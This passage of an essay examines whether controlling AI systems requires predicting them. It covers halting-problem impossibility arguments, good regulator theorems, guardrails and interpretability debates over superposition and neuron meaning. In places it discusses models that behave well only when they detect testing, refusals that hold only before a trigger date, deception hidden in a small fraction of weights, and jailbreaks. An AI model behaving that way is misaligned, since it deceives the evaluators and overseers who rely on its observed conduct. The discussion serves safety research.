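where *x* includes government policy, *ε* is random disturbance and *θ* is a set of numbers fitted to past data. To simulate a new policy, economists changed *x* and kept *θ*. But *θ* reflects how people decide what to buy, make and charge, and those decisions depend partly on what they expect the government to do. A change of policy therefore changes *θ* as well.

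Consumer spending, one of Lucas's examples, shows how this happens. Suppose people spend 90% of the income they expect to last and save every windfall. Over the years, lasting income has had a variance of 8 and windfalls a variance of 1. An economist who fits a line to total income and spending gets a slope of 0.9 × 8/(8 + 1) = 0.8, and correctly expects spending to be about 80 cents higher in a year when income is a dollar higher. The government then hands out one-off payments, hoping people will spend 80 cents of every dollar. People recognise the payments as windfalls and spend none of the money. If the government keeps making such payments until windfalls vary as much as lasting income, the slope falls to 0.9 × 8/(8 + 8) = 0.45, and the old forecasting rule fails too, even though people still spend 90% of their lasting income.

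Lucas mainly criticized the idea, implied by forecasting models, that a government could keep unemployment down by accepting permanently higher inflation. Once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they can build it into wages and prices, and the gain in jobs disappears.

A neural network with fixed weights has no such expectations to revise, so Lucas's argument doesn't apply to steering it during a single run. It can apply to training, which changes the weights. Suppose the two copies in the toy network have separate weights, *u* = *a*·*x* and *v* = *b*·*x*, which both start at 1. A developer wants smaller outputs, sees that *u* tracks them perfectly, and trains the network to make *u*² small. That penalty depends on *a* but not *b*, so training shrinks *a* to zero and leaves *b* unchanged. The probe's score is then zero for every input and no longer predicts the output, which the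 developer has failed to change.

### What the defenders of prediction mean

Someone who thinks that good enough prediction gives control can accept all of these examples. The selection argument ranks actions by E[*U*(*Y*) | do(*a*)], so it requires forecasts of what happens under interventions. Anyone who could make such forecasts for the toy network would know beforehand that setting *u* to 5 leaves the output at 2. Lucas argued that a relationship fitted to past behaviour doesn't predict the effects of policy, not that those effects are unpredictable.

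Defenders can add that scientists already use "prediction" in this more demanding sense. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the predictions a machine-learning model outputs, such as labels or tokens, from the testable expectations that follow from a scientific theory. They argue that people can act on an explanation of a network's internals when the explanation specifies what should happen under changed conditions.

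The reply succeeds, but it makes the original claim much weaker. If "prediction" means interventional prediction, then neither a probe with an AUROC of 1 on ordinary runs nor a long record of correct forecasts about an undisturbed network is evidence of control. The evidence has to come from interventions, though these are easy to run on a network.

The remaining dispute is about how far the results apply to untried requests and interventions, and whether any available intervention produces the behaviour someone wants. Both questions are about particular networks, so a general argument about prediction and control can't settle them.

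Some goals don't require intervening inside the network. A company that only wants to withhold harmful answers has an umbrella problem, so a probe on *u* is enough. If it wants the network to produce a different answer, it has to find *v*.

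## The view that control needs prediction and that prediction is impossible

Peter Kuhn and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in a 2023 essay that nobody may be able to control the most capable AI systems. They claim that making an AI system safe requires predicting some of what it will do, and that computer science gives reasons to doubt that anyone can do this for a sufficiently intelligent system. If both claims are true, researchers trying to give AI systems the right goals may be attempting the impossible. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer this as a possibility to take seriously, and say they haven't proved it.

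### Why knowing the goal doesn't replace a forecast

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe safety as keeping the results of running an AI system inside a target set. The set might contain every future in which humanity survives, or just those in which an assistant never lies to its operators. To know that a system is safe, someone has to predict whether its actions will lead to results in the set.

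Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that control doesn't require predicting every output. Someone who knows that the Go program AlphaGo's goal is to win, for example, doesn't have to predict its next move. One might object that knowing a system's goal is therefore enough, but they ask how anyone would know the goal. If a goal is a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, then naming the goal is already a prediction. If a goal is something the system learns in training, the developer has to find out what it learned. A robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to seek red floors, and could start painting the ground when someone gives it red paint. A goal written directly into the system would solve the problem, but current systems have no such goal beyond the measure of error used to train them.

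Kuhn's *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a shorter version of the argument, applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers who reward an assistant for answers that people like can't tell from this whether what it learns will carry over to situations the training didn't cover.

This is a good argument that nobody can *know* a system is safe without some kind of forecast. It leaves open how detailed the forecast has to be, and whether someone could control a system without one.

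### The halting argument

The case against prediction starts from a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. No program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of a program, uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and does the opposite. If H answers "stops", D runs forever, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, either answer from H is wrong, so H cannot exist.

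Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this result to AI. They argued that a superintelligent system could run any program at all, so strictly containing it would require simulating a program that includes all programs. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the argument, it shows that a universal safety checker could be used to solve the halting problem:

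1. Suppose a checker C can take any program and input, and always say correctly whether the program will ever harm people.
2. Choose any program P and input *x*.
3. Write a program Q that runs P on *x* in isolation, so that P itself can't hurt anyone, and then harms people if P finishes.
4. Q does harm if P stops on *x*, and does none if P runs forever.
5. C's answer about Q therefore reveals whether P stops on *x*. This works for every P and *x*, so C would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can do that, C cannot exist.

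For example, P could test the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop when it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been unable to settle for more than two and a half centuries, is that no such number exists. If an agent will delete a company's records when P finishes, we can't know whether it will ever delete them without settling the conjecture, even though P and the agent's instructions might fit on a single page.

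The argument also applies to properties other than harm. Rice's theorem, a more general result, rules out a universal checker for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

### Other arguments against prediction

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in 2019 that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a system smarter than themselves, even if they know its final goals. He reasoned that a person who could always predict the system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would then be as smart as the system. In chess, anyone who could predict every move of a grandmaster could play like one. But the argument assumes that the person predicts unaided. A developer who plays chess poorly can still predict every move of a chess program by running a second copy of it from the same starting conditions.

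Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about deliberation, that no intelligent system can be certain what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a fairly simple method could forecast a very intelligent system's decisions, the system could use it on itself and be certain in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist. They acknowledge that this only excludes certainty, since a person can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it much. But they argue that when so much is at stake, a probabilistic forecast should come with a proven margin of error, which nobody knows how to provide for such systems.

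The philosopher Marcus Arvan argued in 2024 that no finite amount of testing can establish what a language model has learned. An assistant that refused every request for help building a bomb during testing may have learned to refuse all such requests, only those made before a certain date, or only those phrased in ways the tests covered. Arvan argues that for every rule that fits the tests and produces good behavior, infinitely many rules that produce bad behavior fit equally well. He concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

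Arvan is right that many different rules fit the same test results. Suppose there are only 1,000 possible requests, each of which an assistant should either refuse or answer, and it has handled 900 of them correctly. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways it could handle the other 100, and only one is right every time. But the number of rules doesn't determine how likely each one is. If all 10³⁰ were equally likely, the assistant would have a 50% chance of getting each untested request right, however many tests it had passed. Trained networks often do much better than chance on new inputs, so the rules can't all be equally likely. Arvan's argument does show that passing tests never proves a model will handle untested requests correctly. This is more worrying if a model can tell tests from real use, because it could then more plausibly have learned to behave well only during tests.

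Peter Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, makes a related argument from *computational irreducibility*. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state faster than running the system itself. Astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in the distant future without working through every moment in between, but ecologists often can't do the same for a forest. Park expects advanced AI systems to be more like forests. If so, studying their circuits in detail won't predict their behavior better than running them in the exact environment where people will use them. He compares such work to the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a detailed simulation of the brain, which he considers a failure.

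In replies to Park, other researchers pointed out that networks are much easier to study than brains, because a researcher can read every activation exactly and repeat an experiment on identical copies. Another objection was that predictability comes in degrees, and that calling a system either reducible or irreducible hides this. Park expects coarse models to give some reliable but limited predictions. Similarly, biologists can explain why most sexually reproducing species have about as many male as female offspring, even though they can't forecast most of an animal's traits from first principles.

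Irreducibility is also less of an obstacle for a network with fixed weights than for a forest, because a developer can run a copy of the network on a known input with little compute, whereas nobody can run a copy of a forest. Prediction remains difficult because the developer doesn't know which inputs the network will receive.

### Must a regulator contain a model?

The best-known argument that control requires prediction comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that regulating anything well requires making a model of it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this theorem to argue that even probabilistic forecasts may fail. They take it to mean that whatever controls an AI system must share the AI's structure, which would make the controller about as complex as the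 AI and perhaps as hard to predict.

In the theorem, the system is in some state *s*, the regulator makes a response *r*, and together they determine an outcome *z*. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and is zero if the same one always occurs. If weather changes a room's temperature by *s* degrees and the regulator changes it by *r* degrees, the outcome is *z* = *s* + *r*. The best response is *r* = −*s*, which always gives *z* = 0.

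Conant and Ashby first show that an optimal regulator always produces the same outcome from a given state. Suppose a state occurs 20% of the time, and the regulator tosses a coin to decide whether it leads to outcome A or B. Other states lead to A another 50% of the time and to B another 30%. The totals are then 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. If the regulator always chose A in that state, the totals would be 70% and 30%, and the entropy would fall to 0.88 bits, so the coin toss can't be optimal. The regulator could still vary between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this is unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator makes one fixed response to each state, so its response is a function of the state, *r* = *h*(*s*). Conant and Ashby call this function a model of the system.

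This is much weaker than the claim in their title, and Conant and Ashby note that it applies only to the simplest optimal regulators. *h* may also have very little to do with what people normally call a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that *h* could assign the same action to every state. John Wentworth (2021) adds in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, so a regulator that just copied its input to its output could count as a model. Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that a real model has to make predictions that represent parts of the system and that an agent can use to guide its actions.

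The theorem also doesn't show that a controller must be as complex as what it controls, because *h* can treat many states alike. For example, a safety switch that cuts the power when a server gets too hot has only two actions, leaving the power on or cutting it, for a huge number of server states. The switch works without containing anything like the server's software.

Two later results are attempts to rescue the idea behind the theorem. Wentworth describes conditions in which the simplest optimal regulator must store a model. The regulator receives some information early, uses resources to store it, and later faces one of many tasks that can't be identified in advance. A doctor who examines a patient in the morning and might be asked any question about treatment in the afternoon is in roughly this position. The shortest notes sufficient for every question would record the probability of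 each possible condition, given the examination.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version that covers every good regulator. They show that if a system can keep itself or its surroundings within a target range, an observer can consistently interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the beliefs may be trivial. For example, an observer can interpret a doorstop as having a single unchanging belief, that the door is in one of the positions from which it will stay open. So the theorem doesn't show that a regulator must predict anything in the ordinary sense.

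### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, have stronger evidence that some kinds of control require prediction. They consider an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′ with a fixed probability *P*. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible. They prove that anyone who can see which actions the agent chooses for different goals can work out an estimate *P̂* of every such probability, with an error of at most

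|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

The method offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot is pushing a sticky door that opens 30% of the time. A tester asks the robot to achieve one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes or that it opens more than *k* times. The robot signals its choice with its first action. A capable robot picks the second goal when *k* is small and switches to the first when *k* reaches about 30. The switching point reveals the probability, even if the robot has no explicit record of it. With *δ* = 0.1, the formula guarantees an estimate within 7 percentage points when *n* = 101 and within 0.7 points when *n* = 10,001.

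Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to agents that see only part of their environment.

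If the agent is a developer and the environment is an AI system, the theorem supports the claim that control requires prediction. If a developer could reliably steer the system through many different long sequences of events, their choices would have to contain an accurate prediction of how the system responds.

Versatile control over a long period requires a detailed model, but that is a very demanding kind of control, and a narrower kind may not require one. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can act optimally when its goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Their main theorem also doesn't cover a controller with one fixed aim, such as preventing an assistant from helping with bombs.

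### Thermostats and chaos

An ordinary thermostat does a narrow job without a model. In the earlier example of the heated room, a model predictive controller needs a model of how fast the room loses heat and how much the heater adds. A thermostat only turns the heater on when the temperature falls below 20°C and off when it rises above that. If someone opens a window, the heater stays on longer.

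Conant and Ashby call this kind of regulation *error-controlled* and consider it inferior. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but only after the blood gets too cold. Sensors in the skin let the cow do better by reacting to cold air before its blood temperature falls. A regulator that waits for errors can never remove them completely, so it can't be optimal in Conant and Ashby's sense. This hardly matters when heating a room, but it matters a great deal for an AI agent that might do something irreversible, because its first error could be disastrous.

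Even installing a thermostat takes some prediction. The installer has to know that the heater warms the room, since the same rule connected to an air conditioner would make a cold room colder. To be sure that the thermostat will work all winter, the installer also has to know how fast the room loses heat and how much the heater can supply. At 20°C indoors and 0°C outdoors, the room loses a fifth of the difference, or 4 degrees, every hour. That is all the heater can supply, so the thermostat can't keep the room at 20°C when it's below freezing outside. But the installer doesn't have to predict when the heater will be on at any particular time.

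Chaotic systems can be controlled even though tiny differences in them grow so fast that long-range forecasts are useless. A standard example is the rule *x*′ = 4*x*(1 − *x*), which turns one number between 0 and 1 into the next. An error in *x* roughly doubles at each step on average, so a forecast is worthless after about 30 steps even if the starting value is known to one part in a billion.

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to control chaotic systems with small corrections. A chaotic system passes close to many states or cycles where it would stay if nothing disturbed it. In the example, *x* = 0.75 is such a state, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. The controller waits until *x* comes near 0.75, then slightly adjusts the multiplier 4. A small deviation *d* from 0.75 becomes −2*d* at the next step, and raising the multiplier by *m* adds about 0.19*m*,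 so the two effects cancel when *m* is about 10.7*d*.

If *x* is 0.76 and the controller does nothing, the next value is 0.7296, twice as far from the target of 0.75. If it raises the multiplier to 4.107, the next value is 0.7491. A second, much smaller correction brings *x* to within 0.00001 of the target. If the controller acts only when *x* is within 0.01 of the target, it has to wait well over 100 steps on average for its first chance, and nobody can predict long in advance when that will come. After that, it can hold *x* near the target as long as it keeps making corrections.

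The controller still relies on interventional prediction, but only of what a small adjustment near the target will do at the next step. Once the controller is working, anyone can forecast that *x* will still be close to 0.75 in a thousand steps. Control makes long-range prediction possible here, which reverses the dependence assumed in the pessimistic argument.

### Calculators, networks and agents

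Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves point out a weakness in the claim that prediction is impossible. The halting argument also shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will behave like a calculator, because one can write a program that does correct arithmetic until some program P finishes and then gives wrong answers. Engineers can still make reliable calculators because they only have to build one program whose behaviour they can verify, not judge every possible program.

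A checker also becomes possible if it is allowed to answer "don't know". Many programming languages come with a tool that rejects any program it can't show to be free of certain errors. The tool rejects some harmless programs too, which programmers then rewrite in a form it can accept. A developer could treat AI systems the same way, as long as some useful systems pass. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the burden of proof is on the developer, and that nobody has shown how to build a highly intelligent system that would pass.

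The halting problem doesn't arise for a single pass through a language model. The model has a fixed number of layers, each of which does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the pass always ends. If the developer limits the length of the answer, generating the whole answer always ends too. Trying every prompt of up to 100 tokens would therefore, in principle, show whether the model ever gives a particular answer to any of them.

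A large language model has too many possible prompts to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. A computer that had tried a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tried fewer than 10³⁶. Engineers don't need to test a calculator on every sum, because they know how its circuit carries digits and can reason about all the sums at once. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model, because nobody has a comparable account of how it works. The halting argument doesn't show that this gap in knowledge is permanent.

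AI agents are a harder case because they can write programs, run them, store the results and act on them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a proof by Dale Schuurmans (2023) that a language model with an external memory can carry out any computation. Someone could turn such an agent into the program Q by asking it to run the Goldbach search and delete the records when it finishes. The theorem requires unlimited memory and time, which a real agent doesn't have. An agent limited to a million steps will stop, but there may be no quicker way to find out what it does than to run it for all of them, and its behaviour will also depend on web pages and messages that don't exist yet.

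Control may still be possible, because a developer doesn't have to know in advance whether the agent will ever try to delete the records. A guardrail with a veto can block the deletion when the agent proposes it. The guardrail only has to check that one action, which avoids the undecidable question about everything the agent might ever do. Checking one action can still be difficult, particularly if the harm comes from many innocent-looking steps, but the halting argument doesn't rule it out.

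### How hard it is to find a circuit

If trying every input is infeasible, a developer might look for the circuit behind a behaviour and reason from that. In 2025, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied how much computation it takes to find such a circuit. They defined many versions of the task for multi-layer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that also form part of a transformer. One version is to find the smallest set of units that can reproduce the network's output on a given input. Even a network with only 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, which is too many to check one by one, so the question is whether a better method exists.

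Adolfi and colleagues proved that, for many versions of the problem, no method can be fast on every network, assuming some widely believed conjectures in computer science. Several versions stay hard even if one accepts an approximate answer or limits features such as the size of the circuit.

Some less ambitious tasks are easy, such as finding a set of units that is enough to produce the output. One can remove units one at a time until the output changes. The units that remained just before the change are enough to produce the output, and the last unit removed is necessary to that set. The set may be much larger than the smallest one possible, and it may contain other units that do nothing, but finding it takes at most one test per unit.

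Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. They show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but those may be artificial ones that encode difficult puzzles in their weights. Trained networks might be easier. Training is also hard in the worst case, even for some networks with only three units, yet developers train networks with billions of weights. Similarly, software for checking logical formulas solves many industrial problems with millions of variables, although the general problem is a standard example of a hard one.

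These successes are a reason to keep trying, but they don't guarantee that circuit discovery will succeed too. When training goes badly, the error stays high and the developer can see it. When a fast method returns the wrong circuit, the researcher may not notice, because a circuit can fit every input they tried and fail on others. Even the right circuit for one input may be of little use for another.

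### Forecasting the winner

These arguments against prediction are all strongest against forecasts that must be exact or certain. Safety often requires only a coarser forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a well-known example in 2008: someone watching the world chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weaker opponent can't predict his moves, but can be very confident that he will win. In one reply to Park, a researcher makes the same point about AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go.

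The rating system used in chess calculates a player's expected score from the difference in ratings, without any information about openings, tactics or the position on the board. A player rated *g* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*g*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. A grandmaster rated 2800 therefore has an expected score of 0.999 against a club player rated 1600.

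It can be possible to predict a system's results without predicting its actions, and control mostly concerns results. The pessimistic argument works only if the kind of prediction that control requires is also the kind that is impossible. Control requires rough forecasts of whether the results will be acceptable, and sometimes accurate forecasts of the next step. The impossibility proofs rule out a forecaster that is always right about every system.

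But the forecast about Kasparov also assumes that he is trying to win, which is a safe assumption given his record and the prize money. If someone had secretly paid him to lose, the forecast would be wrong even though he was just as strong a player, and his earlier games wouldn't reveal the bribe. When people use an AI system for thousands of different tasks, it is often unclear what the system is trying to do, and a record of good behaviour only partly removes the doubt. This is one reason many researchers want to examine the system's computation directly.

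## The view that a network's internals can be understood in full

Some researchers think people can eventually understand everything important that happens inside a neural network. Barez and colleagues call this aim *ambitious interpretability*. Its supporters expect a trained network to contain an orderly algorithm that nobody wrote but people can recover piece by piece. They want to describe nearly all of the network in terms a person can follow.

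Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, began this programme at Google and continued it at OpenAI. In TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, he asks, "What are the algorithms that are embedded in these models?" He thinks the answer might finally let companies ensure that AI systems follow human rules. In 2020 Olah, Nick Cammarata and other colleagues proposed studying a network as a biologist studies tissue under a microscope. They would find out what makes a single unit, or *neuron*, *fire* (activate strongly), and trace its connections to other neurons.

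They had already found some order this way in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. One of its neurons detects cars partly by responding when wheel detectors fire below the body of the car. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of neurons that together respond to curves at every orientation, and its experiments suggest that these neurons rarely, if ever, serve another function.

There is also a general reason to expect order inside a network that recognises cars in new photographs: it can't rely on memory of old ones, so it must use regularities that real cars share. Commenters on *Zoom In*, the 2020 article that set out the programme, compared two kinds of computation. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, produces so many recurring patterns that a program can skip ahead by reusing earlier results. SHA-256, a standard method of scrambling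 data, allows no such shortcut because its designers set out to prevent one. Supporters of the ambitious view expect trained networks to be more like the Game of Life. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explicitly assume that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

### Why partial understanding may not be enough

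In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes a practical case for studying a model's internals. He argues that nobody can rule out deception by watching how a model behaves, much as nobody can identify a terrorist just by asking. Similarly, developers learn that a model can be *jailbroken*, or prompted to ignore its safeguards, only when someone finds a prompt that works. If they could see the mechanism behind jailbreaks, they might be able to block them all at once.

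Anthropic's stated goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", which is a lower standard than full understanding. Amodei compared this to an MRI scan and bet strongly that the field would have a reliable one within five to ten years. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

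Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal of full understanding in late 2025, when some others in the field were turning to more modest goals. He compared testing a model from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test reveals a little, and the tester can keep a wrong assumption for a long time, whereas a proper debugger often exposes several at once. He also argued that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from present ones, and that people who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

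A full understanding of a network matters most for showing that something is absent. A researcher can show that a network has a mechanism for deceiving people by finding one, but showing that it has none requires accounting for every part that could contribute to one. A commenter on *Zoom In* worried that researchers would become good at telling stories about 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% hid something important. In Arvan's example of an assistant that refuses bomb requests only before a certain date, the weights responsible might be a tiny fraction of the total.

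### Why neurons looked tangled

The main obstacle has been *polysemantic* neurons, which seem to respond to several unrelated things. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they could interpret some neurons immediately, but the vast majority looked like incoherent mixtures of words and concepts.

The usual explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that very small networks do use it. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were rare enough, it stored them as five arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

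Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 also registers as cos 72°, or about 0.31, along each neighbour, and as a negative number along the other two arrows. If the network sets anything up to 0.31 to zero, it identifies any single feature correctly. But if two features that aren't neighbours occur together, each falls to 0.19 and the one between them rises to 0.62. The network then misses both features and detects one that isn't there. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of inputs, a given pair coincides only once in 10,000 inputs, so the network can store three extra features with only a few mistakes.

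In large networks, features that rarely occur together may share neurons, even if they have nothing in common. If so, a list of what makes a neuron fire could be very misleading, which is why many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders. Even Olah, quoted in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, thought that much of a network might be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

### The cat-and-car neuron

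Cammarata helped to popularise superposition, but on 15 October 2026 he argued that the field had misread its own evidence. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, claims that most neurons already do something people can understand, so researchers can study them without untangling the network first. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup.

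The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* presents the older view that, as far as anyone can tell, no shared feature explains this. Cammarata had looked hundreds of times at the pictures that activate it before he spent a few seconds asking what they might all show. He decided the neuron detects V shapes.

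IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also fires for fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to the Hindustan Times, it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata devised the V-shape description to fit the neuron's response to cats and cars, so flames and pool tables are better evidence for it than cats and cars are. But AISafety.info also lists cat legs among the things that activate the neuron, and the description has to explain those too.

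The other famous example of superposition was a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah found it in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

### Recursive generalization

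Cammarata's rival explanation is *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron starts with one function during training and develops related ones, which can lead to others. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated, but each step made sense given the one before.

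Another neuron fired mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, a code that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had at last found an arbitrary mixture. He then decoded the addresses and found "pr" words in them.

An observer may lack the concept needed to interpret a neuron. In a discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a commenter imagines a neuron that fires more when a system gets warmer and also when two gases mix. The neuron would look polysemantic to anyone who hadn't heard of entropy, which rises in both cases.

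If superposition is the right explanation, a network with too few neurons should pack unrelated things together, whereas if recursive generalization is right, its neurons should cover broader categories. Cammarata trained updated versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that neurons in the smaller versions did cover broader categories. In small versions one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds.

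He also reports that almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99–100% of them were. This is his strongest evidence, because it suggests that poor design caused much of the difficulty in interpreting the original network. Language models may still have superposition, since they have to represent far more than a photograph classifier does.

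### How many neurons have one meaning

In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, by its most generous measure. The Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500. Neurons in many current models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign, or *pole*, may have a different function. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

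With a random sample of 500, chance could move the 70% figure by about four percentage points either way, but the judgement of what counts as one meaning could move it much further. Cammarata mostly considers strong activations. A neuron that fires strongly for the *Titanic* also fires weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so including weak activations makes its meaning look broader. The count also depends on whether the same idiom in two languages is one meaning or two. Poor tools can also make a neuron's meanings look less related than they are. An automatic tool that examined only earlier words gave the *Titanic* neuron unrelated meanings, when the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

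Cammarata thinks the exact percentage matters little, and says he included one because early readers wanted a rough number. But many people repeated the jump from 1.7% to 90%. The two figures describe different models and use different measures, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers the essay good work, points out in *I Can See Everything* that they aren't directly comparable.

### From neurons to a complete picture

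Some readers called the essay a major moment in the history of science. One observer quoted in *I Can See Everything* said that most of that excitement came from people at OpenAI who didn't work on interpretability, and that researchers in the field, including Gao, thought the work was merely fine.

IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a single meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. His worry is fair, because an imaginative person can find something in common between almost any two things. A description is much more convincing if it also predicts when the neuron won't fire, as the V-shape description does for the snail's shell.

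Nanda's other objection applies even if every neuron has one clear meaning. The Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with a representation of socks, could be part of a plan to take over the world. Knowing what each neuron detects would not reveal the plan. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups, so nobody can inspect every combination separately.

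In an essay, Cammarata compares a network to a crossword, where each solved clue narrows the possibilities for the rest. He suggests that understanding the whole network may therefore be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. He expects that a broad label such as "deception" covers several smaller mechanisms that matter for safety, which researchers would find only by tracing how neurons work together. The comparison is limited, because a crossword's grid shows which answers cross, while researchers have to work out which of a network's connections matter on which inputs. Cammarata also raises the idea that studying neurons might be most of what the field needs, but he calls it "highly speculative".

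Clean neurons also wouldn't remove superposition from the residual stream. Each neuron in GPT-2 XL writes along its own direction into a stream of 1,600 numbers, and at most 1,600 directions can be at right angles to each other in that space. With 307,200 neurons, many of the directions must overlap. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, describes MLPs as already fairly tractable but suggests separate methods for attention and the residual stream. Other research still builds on superposition, including *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026).

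### Tests since the essay

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model whose layers each contain many small MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them on each token. When they kept the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's error rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drives each neuron and how later parts of the model use its output. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than any other, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

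They also tested whether descriptions of neurons could predict anything, which partly addresses Nanda's complaint about loose definitions. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and another model used it to judge which passages would make the neuron fire. The model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This test is fairly easy, because a description as vague as "geography" would distinguish a passage about Colorado from most random passages. In a harder test, a model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token. When the neuron was deleted, substituting these estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage in passages where the neuron was strongly active. This is good for a short description, but the test didn't measure how well the network would work if descriptions replaced all its neurons at once.

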